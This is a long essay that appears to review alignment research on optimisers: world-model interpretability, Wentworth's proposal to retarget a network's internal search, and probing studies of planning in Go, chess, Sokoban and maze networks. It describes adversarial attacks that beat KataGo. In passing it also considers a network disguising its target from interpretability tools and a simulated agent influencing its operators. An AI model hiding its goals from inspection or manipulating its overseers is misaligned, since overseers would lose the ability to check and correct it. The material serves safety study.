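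One commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in your head, yet people can find and understand the article they need. This is a good answer, because the theorem limits how short a predictor can be and places no limit on how well its parts separate. But it isn't evidence that a powerful world model would separate as neatly as Wikipedia does. A researcher in program induction thought the agenda would need to come close to completely solving that field, and couldn't see what advantage Ruthenis had over the people already working on it. Ruthenis chose to give his reasons privately.

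Other objections concerned safety. A commenter who appears to be Steven Byrnes argued that building a good world model requires agency, because there are endless facts to learn about even the wrinkles in shirts, and only something with goals has a reason to study one fact over another. If that is right, whoever builds the model must also build an agent and align its goals. Ruthenis answered that people can choose the data, and that the model can store general concepts and combine them when a human operator asks, instead of working out every fact in advance.

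Another commenter pointed out that the world contains agents, so an accurate model of it must model them. A simulated agent that suspected it was in a simulation might try to influence the people running it. The commenter thought researchers would have to solve value alignment again to prevent this. Ruthenis had already listed such agents among the main dangers. He suggested leaving agents out of the data, since a model of biology or physics might be enough for medical uses. He also suggested using abstract summaries of agents instead of detailed simulations. The commenter agreed that physics and biology were less worrying, but thought agents had left traces in nearly all the observations people could collect, so removing those traces would make the model unreliable.

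Both replies make the model safer by making it narrower. A model of cell biology with a human asking the questions is plausibly safe, but it is further from the general-purpose system that premise 5 requires.

People might also give the model a goal. In an earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis suggested that people could write a general search algorithm by hand, run it on a readable world model and choose a concept from the model as its target. That choice would play the same role as the line `goal = d1`, but for a model of the whole world. A commenter objected that two agents can share a world model and want opposite things. Ruthenis replied that he never claimed otherwise, and that a readable model matters because it lets people specify what the search should aim for. Another reader worried that the model might contain several concepts that roughly match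 what people mean, with nothing to show which one to use. A hand-written search would then optimise hard for whichever concept people picked, and exploit any mistakes in the model's predictions.

### Why a planner finds the errors

In the maze, the correct path to the goal has seven steps. If the labeller mislabels the wall at c1 as floor, the map has a three-step path straight along the bottom row, so A* chooses it and the robot drives into the wall. Mislabelling either of the other two walls would not shorten the path. The planner favours false shortcuts created by labelling errors, just as it favours roads whose travel times a map underestimates, but most other errors make no difference.

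Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 walls that each block a shortcut, and a labeller independently mistakes each wall for floor 1% of the time. A robot that picked one of these walls at random would find it mislabelled 1% of the time. But the chance that the map contains at least one false shortcut is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, and A* searches for the shortest path. A labeller that is 99% accurate on average can therefore be wrong nearly every time at the place the planner chooses.

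The warehouse robot could back away from the wall, correct its map and plan again, but a system can't recover this way if its first mistake does lasting damage.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best-studied case is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines an explicit tree search, which explores possible moves and replies, with a trained network that guides it. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search can rarely reach the end of a game, so it relies on these estimates. The search's effort is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines for each move.

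Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries could play only legal moves and had no access to KataGo's weights, but during training they could query its network on any position.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used on KataGo. It got the network to pass when the adversary was ahead on points, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can't affect the result. The rule stopped this attack completely and left KataGo almost as strong. This shows the value of explicit structure, since nobody had to retrain the network or find out why it passed.

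The researchers then attacked the version with the rule. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against this version without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo, it won more than 97% of games at superhuman settings and 72% at 10 million visits. Yet the adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

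Search helped less than one might expect because the same network evaluates the final position of every line of play that stops before the capture. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, searching more of these lines mostly repeats the mistake. Deeper search sometimes reaches the capture, which probably explains why the adversary won less often at 10 million visits.

KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence and two others. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, in case the weakness came from the network type. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by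 the research group FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did some good. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, and the defender from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already met. One attacker that took little compute to train beat that defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues say that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. But a slightly different ring, no harder for a person to deal with, could defeat the program again.

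They also found an attack without a ring. It led the December 2023 KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's code enforces the rule, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves, but the network still misjudged the position.

KataGo is a hard test in one respect, because ordinary planners don't face an opponent trained to find their errors. Here the adversary did most of the searching for errors, whereas the warehouse planner finds the false shortcut by itself. In other respects the test is easier, because KataGo has advantages that are all rare in real tasks: exact rules, a perfect world model, an undisputed target and average play far better than any person's.

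### What this means for premise 4

According to Premise 4, people can close the gap between an optimiser's target and what they wanted by designing the optimiser from understood parts. Neurosymbolic systems support this where the written code can prevent the harm whatever the network does. KataGo never makes an illegal move, and with the added rule it can't lose by passing too soon. The cart can't pass the 100 mark as long as its position reading is right. Such guarantees are possible only for harms that people can define exactly, in terms of something the system can measure reliably.

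They don't support it where the search depends on a trained part's evaluations. KataGo's designers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go define winning exactly. But the search usually can't reach the end of the game, so it looks for positions that the network rates as likely wins. It therefore uses a learned quantity where A* has `goal = d1`. This can go wrong if the network misjudges positions that the search, or an opponent, can reach, even if the network isn't a learned optimiser.

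Explicit structure at least narrows down the cause. Anyone can check that KataGo's search follows its code, so the fault must lie mainly in the trained evaluation. Tseng and colleagues showed that the older type of network wasn't the cause, and suspect that training through self-play led KataGo to learn a faulty test for whether stones are safe. But they couldn't say which positions would fool it next without training another attacker. Nobody can state when the evaluation fails, so it is still not an understood part by the standard set out earlier.

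## Giving a trained network's internal search a new target

The third route is to find a search inside a trained network and give it a new target. John Wentworth, who made the argument about labels, proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He had noticed that people often describe a complicated safety scheme and then add that it would work better with good interpretability tools, which help people work out what happens inside a network. He argued that with really good tools, people could skip the scheme and set the network's target directly.

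Wentworth makes two assumptions. One is that the network has an internal concept matching something people would want as a target, such as what its user intends. This relies on some version of the natural abstractions hypothesis, which Ruthenis's agenda also uses. The other is that the network has learned a general-purpose search, meaning a process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan for whichever one it receives. Engineers would then take three steps:

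1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the target they have chosen.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The maze agent learned to seek red things when its trainers wanted it to seek doors. If it also has a concept of a door, and its search accepts either concept as a goal, engineers could replace "red" with "door". The agent would then navigate to a blue door as skilfully as it used to navigate to red objects.

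This makes the proposal a hybrid in which training supplies the search and the concepts, and people set the target. Engineers don't have to understand how the search finds good plans, as long as they can tell where the goal enters it. One commenter noted that the third step would also work if programmers wrote the search and only the world model came from training.

Wentworth says that retargeting eliminates the inner problem, because people set the internal target directly. The outer problem remains, since somebody still has to choose the right target. He thinks this is progress, because other proposals tend to move the hardest part of the problem from one black box to another. But retargeting eliminates the inner problem only if everything important the network does passes through the search. An agent with a retargeted search and a separate, habitual pull towards red things would still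 sometimes go to the wrong object.

Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training. But the method was still the last step of his preferred plan at the end of 2025, according to *The Plan* (2025), although his research is mostly about abstraction.

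He argues that if either assumption is false, many rival schemes are in trouble too, and a network without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous anyway. The second claim is not very reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real harm and nobody has shown that they contained such a search.

### Heuristics from dropped constraints

Wentworth begins his case for expecting general-purpose search with a list of tasks that one acquaintance had to do at work, such as finding housing for 13 people on two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The man did most of these tasks only once, so he can't have had a separate skill for each.

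Training may favour networks whose search accepts any goal, since it tends towards simple solutions. Such a search is also useful within a single task, because solving a large problem usually means solving smaller ones.

A search needs heuristics to be fast, and a network can't have learned a heuristic for a goal it has never had. Wentworth proposes relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using that solution to guide the search on the original problem. Someone planning a trip to the shops might first consider only when they are free, then choose a shop and a route.

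The maze from the beginning shows how this works:

```
3   .  .  .  .
2   .  #  #  .
1   S  .  #  G
    a  b  c  d
```

If we drop the rule against walking through walls, the shortest route is the number of columns plus the number of rows, which is the heuristic A* used earlier. If we also drop the rule that moves must follow the grid, the shortest route is a straight line, with length

√(columns² + rows²)

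This formula is not specific to d1. The table shows the estimates from the two cells next to the start for three goals.

| Goal | Estimate from a2 | Estimate from b1 | Cell A* tries first |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | b1 |
| a3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | a2 |
| d3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | b1 |

When the goal is d1 or d3, the search first tries b1, which is a dead end, and then tries a2. It still returns a shortest path every time, because the straight-line estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. Changing the goal did not require designing a new heuristic.

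Other heuristics depend on the environment but still serve many goals. In this maze, c3 is the only open cell in column c, so every route between the left side and column d goes through it. Knowing this helps with any journey from one side to the other. Wentworth expects trained networks to contain both general methods for producing heuristics and stored facts of this kind.

### The outermost call

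A search that breaks problems into smaller ones has many goals at once. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that some part of the system must keep choosing new goals for the search. He asked whether engineers were meant to replace that part with a fixed target.

Wentworth replied that the search chooses most of these goals itself, by calling itself on subproblems. Engineers should leave those calls alone and change only the outermost one. In pseudocode:

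```
function search(goal, place):
    if one action reaches goal from place:
        return that action
    solve an easier version with some constraints dropped
    use the answer to choose a subgoal
    first = search(subgoal, place)
    rest  = search(goal, where first ends)
    return first followed by rest

plan = search(TARGET, here)     # outermost call: change only this
```

Suppose the target is d1 and the search, starting at a1, chooses c3 as its subgoal. It then calls itself twice, once to get from a1 to c3 and once to get from c3 to d1. If engineers overwrote the goal in every call with d1, the first of these calls would search for a way from a1 to d1 instead of to c3. It would choose c3 as its subgoal again, that goal would be overwritten too, and the search would never finish.

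Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly work like this, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would then fail. But he had also asked why training wouldn't build in a fixed target, such as a concept of reward, if a fixed target does no harm. Wentworth answered by explaining why the inner calls must accept many goals, but the outermost goal may never have changed during training. Training could therefore have spread that goal through the weights, and engineers can replace `TARGET` easily only if the network stores it in one place.

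### How much of the work the search does

Shah's main doubt was about the amount of computation required. A network with time for only 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans, and retargeting the final comparison may not achieve much.

As a made-up example, suppose the part that proposes plans was trained on the old target, and only one in a million of its proposals would serve the new one. A search that picks the best of ten proposals has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a suitable plan. Using a million proposals raises the chance to 63% but takes 100,000 times as much computation.

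Wentworth thought Shah was assuming that search means trying every option, when A* shows that it doesn't have to. Shah replied that A* would be even harder to retarget, because engineers would have to change its heuristic as well as its goal, and powerful heuristics are likely to be very specific to one goal.

The maze illustrates Shah's point. The best possible heuristic for reaching d1 is a table of the true number of steps to it from every cell (6 from a2, 8 from b1, and so on). With this table, A* goes straight to d1 and never enters the dead end. If the goal changes to b1, right beside the start, but the table stays the same, a2 has f = 1 + 6 = 7 and b1 has f = 1 + 8 = 9. The value stays at 7 all the way round to d1, so A* explores every other cell in the maze before it takes the single step to b1.

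Relaxation avoids this trouble, but the straight-line estimate is slower than the table when the goal is d1. A network that only ever pursues one goal would do better with the table. Shah therefore asked why training would produce a general search in a system with one overall goal. Wentworth was thinking of a system that uses its search for many subgoals, where storing a table for each would take too much space.

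Another commenter made a similar objection using the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle be used for any goal, but it is strong because of its heuristics for estimating which moves are likely to win. If the goal were changed to maximising its number of pawns, say by keeping as many as possible until move 60, those heuristics would be no use, and neither would its tables of solved endgames. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably need a separate learning process.

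The commenter expected an enormous loss of speed, like the difference between sorting a list by random shuffling and sorting it with quicksort, a standard method. For 20 items, shuffling takes about 2 billion billion attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 70 comparisons. But quicksort can sort by size, date or anything else, depending on which comparison the programmer passes to it, so the example also shows that a fast method can take its target as an input.

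Others replied that Stockfish is the wrong comparison for the systems people worry about, because an artificial general intelligence must cope with tasks unlike those it trained on and so can't depend entirely on specialised heuristics. The first commenter answered that general ability can be very uneven. People can attempt almost anything, yet they seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and they build specialised machines for many tasks. A retargeted system might likewise be competent at its new goal but much worse than it was at the old one.

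Whether this matters depends on competition from unmodified systems. One participant expected that people with tools this good would retarget all the relevant systems, which would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough. The commenter thought that even moderate competition would favour the unmodified systems. This concern falls under premise 5, since a safe optimiser is little help if people choose a stronger one. The objection is also weaker when the new target is close to the old one. A system trained to carry out instructions would probably keep most of its useful heuristics if retargeted to what the user intends, whereas a chess engine retargeted to hoard pawns would not.

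### Finding the search

The second step assumes that researchers would recognise a search if they saw one. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that researchers know little about which algorithms networks learn, and that search can take many more forms than the usual examples suggest. A network's search need not resemble A*, which keeps a list of open cells.

One reader asked whether anyone who could recognise general-purpose search in code could simply write it, and so build a general intelligence by hand. If so, the third route would be no easier than the first two. But recognising where a goal enters a process takes less knowledge than building the process, and retargeting depends on that difference being large. A mechanic, for example, can find the steering column in a car without being able to design the engine.

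Shah also worried about what happens if the tools only partly work. He preferred schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In a debate, even a weak tool could help one debater show that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens, whereas a partial retargeting is no use. Another commenter suggested that if researchers can read a search's target but not change it safely, they can restart training with different settings and check the target again.

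A network might also hide its target. If it pursues something its developers would remove, and can predict that they will look for it, it has a reason to make its internals misleading. One proposal is to run the interpretability tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that researchers see the target before the network can disguise it. This sounds very expensive, though it fits Wentworth's expectation that engineers would retarget the search while it was still forming.

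### Whether the concept keeps its meaning

For the first step, a network's concept does not have to match the human one exactly. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth argues that a rough match is enough if it is equally rough everywhere. Let U be a plan's value to people and V its score according to the network's concept, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the plan with the highest V and y the plan with the highest U, then

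U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

So the plan the search picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. If the best plan is worth 100 and ε is 1, the chosen plan is worth at least 98, however hard the system searches.

The difficulty is the word "never", because no such ε exists with the heavy-tailed errors described earlier. Wentworth gives the example of a Soviet factory that made useless thumbtacks when planners counted its nails, and useless lumps of metal when they weighed them. Both measures were reasonable for ordinary nails but worthless for the products the factory then chose to make.

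Precise definitions can sometimes prevent this. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they only ensure that the signal is uncorrelated with the secrets, an eavesdropper may still recover them from more complicated patterns. They need the signal to have zero mutual information with the secrets. Mutual information covers every kind of statistical dependence, so an eavesdropper could then learn nothing about the secrets from the signal. Wentworth hopes for definitions this good in alignment, but nobody has one for "what the user intends".

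Even a good match may not last. Jozdien, another alignment researcher, calls this the pointer resolution problem. A network learns a concept only as precisely as training requires, so engineers may aim the search at something vague. Jozdien compares this to an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. "Soul" doesn't correspond neatly to anything in a modern account of animals, so anyone trying to give a helpful answer has to guess what the altruist cares about.

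Suppose a network has seen only hinged doors, and engineers aim its search at its concept of a door. The network later learns about archways, which lead through a wall but have no hinged panel, and cupboards, which have a hinged panel but lead nowhere. Its old concept could develop into either "way through" or "hinged panel", and nothing the engineers did determines which.

Jozdien suggests making the target part of training throughout, so that the concept becomes more precise as the network learns. But this requires developers to specify the target well enough to train on it, and Jozdien accepts that training on a weak substitute would be risky. Wentworth's proposal was appealing largely because the network would supply the concept.

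It is also hard to choose when to retarget the search. Early in training, the network is less able to hide its target, but the search can only be aimed at crude concepts. Further training improves those concepts but also makes the network better able to mislead. Retargeting repeatedly would help with both problems only if the tools kept working throughout training.

Some human concepts may never closely match a network's own. A commenter on *The Plan* argued that ideas such as love and humour depend on having a human kind of mind, so they may be natural for people but not for AI systems. Wentworth had already guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's terms than "human values".

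### Could anyone retarget a person?

Shah asked Wentworth whether someone who fully understood a person's brain and could edit it could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected not, because he thinks people rely mainly on skills tuned to familiar situations and search only a little. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already accept arbitrary jobs from others and work out how to do them, so something in them must take goals as inputs. He added that most people rarely use this ability and mostly repeat what they have done before. Someone whose search was fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human.

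The argument resumed at the end of 2025 in the comments on *The Plan*. One commenter imagined editing a person so that they would prove the Riemann hypothesis, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life. The commenter thought that, after perhaps a century of research, an edit might get someone to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes before their ordinary values took over again, because those values are spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships with other people. The commenter argued that we shouldn't infer that a mind has a slot for its ultimate goal just because its search accepts temporary goals.

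Another participant replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had completely different goals, and the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones. Planning therefore seems largely independent of what a person wants, at least for short periods. An edit that started this kind of hypothetical reasoning and kept it going indefinitely would already redirect a lot of ability.

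The first commenter tested this on a milder case, in which somebody wants a clever person, alone for 50 years on a well-supplied island, to spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person will wonder why they are working on it. Removing the ability to ask such questions would probably ruin their mathematics, since mathematicians constantly have to decide which questions are worth pursuing. False memories of a promised reward might keep them at work, but offering a real reward would be simpler. After some hours of thought, the commenter still found the idea implausible but was somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if losing about nine-tenths of the person's effort was acceptable.

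People clearly have something like the pseudocode's `search(goal, place)` and can call it with almost any goal, as Wentworth's evidence indicates. It is far less clear that they have one outermost call from which all the others follow, and if they don't, there is no single line to change. Networks may differ from people in this respect, and if the commenter is right, retargeting requires that they do.

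## What has been found when researchers looked for search inside networks

Researchers have begun to check whether trained networks contain anything like the line `plan = search(TARGET, here)`. Most have studied small game-playing networks, because people can recognise a good plan in a game.

A network can contain a plan without containing a search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They say that a network causally represents a plan if it passes two tests:

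- **Prediction.** A probe, meaning a simple model such as logistic regression, can read the future actions from the network's current activations.
- **Causality.** If researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, the network's plan changes to match. A change of this kind is a causal intervention.

They define search more strictly, as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

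A network trained only on the small maze introduced at the beginning could store the moves up, up, right, right, right, down, down. A probe could read all seven moves before the agent moved, and changing the second to "right" would send the agent into the wall at b2. The network would pass both tests even though it had never compared two routes and contained no search to retarget or goal to change.

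### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal inside a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The network came from Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the CoinRun experiment. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

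In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy using three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the network was more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than the number of steps alone would suggest.

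About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works as a rough map of the maze. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels that are most active where the cheese is. To test them, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in these channels with those from a run on another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

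Mini and colleagues then raised one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, chosen from one of these channels. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The edit worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure success, they took the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to a square and calculated their geometric mean:

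(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. A network that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would have less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-step path without a mistake, though it might still arrive by a detour. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

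This is the closest any of the game experiments came to changing `goal = d1`. However, the edit works like a false report of where the cheese is. The network's goal stays the same, so engineers couldn't use the edit to make the agent look for a door. The pull towards the corner also remained. The study was about goals, not search, and its results don't require the network to compare routes.

### Look-ahead in chess

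Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines a hand-written tree search with a trained network, as KataGo does for Go. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines whether the network that suggests moves looks ahead by itself, without the tree search.

The researchers used chess puzzles with one clearly best line of play, in which the player makes moves 1 and 3 and the opponent makes move 2. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could test one square at a time. They changed a position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the same move. They then copied one square's activations from the changed position into a run on the original. Copying the square where move 3 would land lowered the odds of the correct move 1 by an unusually large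 amount.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. Jenner and colleagues also found heads that pass information from the square of move 3 back to the square of move 1. A simple probe predicted move 3 with 92% accuracy in chess positions where Leela finds a single best line.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work to moves 5 and 7. The probe was much less accurate for move 7, which seems to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The importance of later moves varied greatly between types of puzzle. The paper also reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which would bring it closer to search.

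*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that look-ahead often does not decide Leela's moves, so giving the look-ahead a new target might not change what Leela plays for. The study used a method that shows which move the network would choose if the layers after a given point added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. The study collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In all the forgotten puzzles, the network would probably have found the rest of the line if somebody had played the first move for it. Nearly half of them end in checkmate.

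The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed its activations away from concepts related to safety, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

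Engineers can't just remove the late layers, because those layers also make the network much stronger. Removing only the last one lowers the network's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from about 2,270 to 1,670. Anyone who gave Leela's look-ahead a new target would still have to deal with these preferences for safe moves, which can override the look-ahead's results.

### A plan in Sokoban

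The fullest account of planning inside a network comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes in an 8 × 8 area surrounded by walls.

The network, a 2019 design called DRC(3,3), has 1.29 million parameters. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it carries activations over from one move to the next. Its trainers gave it no world model or search algorithm. It learned from rewards alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

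In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it. The probe got at least 90% of these pushes right 50 steps before they happened. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe read a different direction, and the network followed the edit 49% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have jammed a box. The success rate rises to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when at least one of the three other directions works.

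The plan also gets better with time. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The plan that the probe reads improves faster during these circles than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removes about three-quarters of these early circles.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar network and watched its plans form. The network built several chains of planned pushes at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, much as a standard method called bidirectional search does. In some levels it first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but they describe this evidence as qualitative.

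In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best one. They couldn't train a probe to read a plan's value, and they found no link between how much extra time helped on a level and how many places A* had to explore to solve it.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

A probe can show that a network contains a plan, but not how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the weights. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which is a grid that matches the level.

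The researchers labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. If a "right" channel for boxes is highly active on a square, a box on that square will move right. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark targets, eight pass on the agent's next move, and 21 have no pattern the researchers could find.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current image. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but doing this to a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

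The network builds paths with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activation from its own and its neighbours' old ones. Suppose a box (B) is in a corridor, five squares to the left of a target (T). In simplified form, the "right" channel fills up like this, with > marking active squares:

```
square         1  2  3  4  5  6
contents       B  .  .  .  .  T
first pass     >  .  .  .  >
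second pass    >  >  .  >  >
third pass     >  >  >  >  >
```

Some kernels start a chain at each end, and others extend the chains one square at a time until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, and the same extension kernels carry these back along the chain, which erases it. If two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

In one level, a chain growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so it went straight on, followed a passage and hit a wall. Negative activation from the wall then spread back along the chain, weakening it as far as the junction, and the chain took the turn instead. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a path through the wall.

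This is better evidence of search than the 2024 paper had, because its definition allows partial plans, and the network extends, weakens and chooses between partial plans. But the network chooses square by square, and nothing in the mechanism as described adds up the score of one complete plan and compares it with another's.

The 2025 paper goes further and calls the network a learned optimiser whose objective differs slightly from its reward. The reward favours short solutions because each step subtracts 0.1 points, but the path channels contain no measure of length. The network usually picks short paths only because their two ends meet sooner. To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished paths to the same target, one of length 13 and one of length 7. The network chose the longer path when each had two squares left to fill, but chose the shorter when the longer had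 three left and the shorter had two.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires a target that the system explicitly represents. The Sokoban network marks the target squares, but its preference for connecting boxes to them is spread across many kernels. Whether that counts as an explicit target depends partly on what "explicit" means. The spread matters for retargeting because engineers can't replace the preference by changing a single stored value.

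The explanation also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how the network decides when to switch between boxes, and a slight change to an obstacle or the agent's position sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

### What the edits change

The 2025 paper also reports how often editing a group of channels made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen. The table includes the 2024 probes for comparison.

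| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The most reliable edits are the least useful for retargeting, because they act right next to the output and so amount to choosing the agent's move for it. Editing the path channels changes part of the plan, but the measure is still only whether the agent's move changes.

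Bush and colleagues changed an agent's whole route by editing the network's activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, edited the activations to represent the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and marked the first step of the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so the edits had to leave the network's goal unchanged. The researchers also had to repeat the edit to the short route at every step.

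When Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) stopped imposing a poor plan on the network, it usually made a better one and followed it. They suspect that their edits were partly responsible, since changing one square leaves contradictory information on the others. But we would also expect this if the edits left the goal unchanged. Blocking or reopening a cell in the A* maze doesn't affect `goal = d1`, so the algorithm finds another way to d1 while the cell is blocked and goes back to the shortest path once it is open again.

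A permanent edit to the network's weights also left its goal of pushing boxes onto targets unchanged, although it was an impressive use of an explanation to repair a network. In levels much larger than the training ones, paths fade before their two ends can meet. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the paths by a constant, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level with 16 times the area of any it had trained on. (The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but an appendix says 1.2 worked and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) They also had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only one size of level, with a simple probe.

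The targets enter the network as red squares in the image, so anyone can redirect the boxes by moving the squares, without looking inside the network. It is much less clear how to give the network a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets, because the kernels developed to connect boxes with targets. Engineers who hoped to intervene before such a structure formed would also have to act early, because the competition between directions was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, or less than 1%.

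### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it has to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "fright". It could choose "night" before it starts the second line, then write a line that ends with it. Or it could start the line without a plan and choose a rhyme for "fright" only when it reaches the end of the line.

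In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Information about the rhyme seemed to move to the line break before the second line began. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compare the computing power this method needs to that of training a second model. They looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, using only probes and copied activations.

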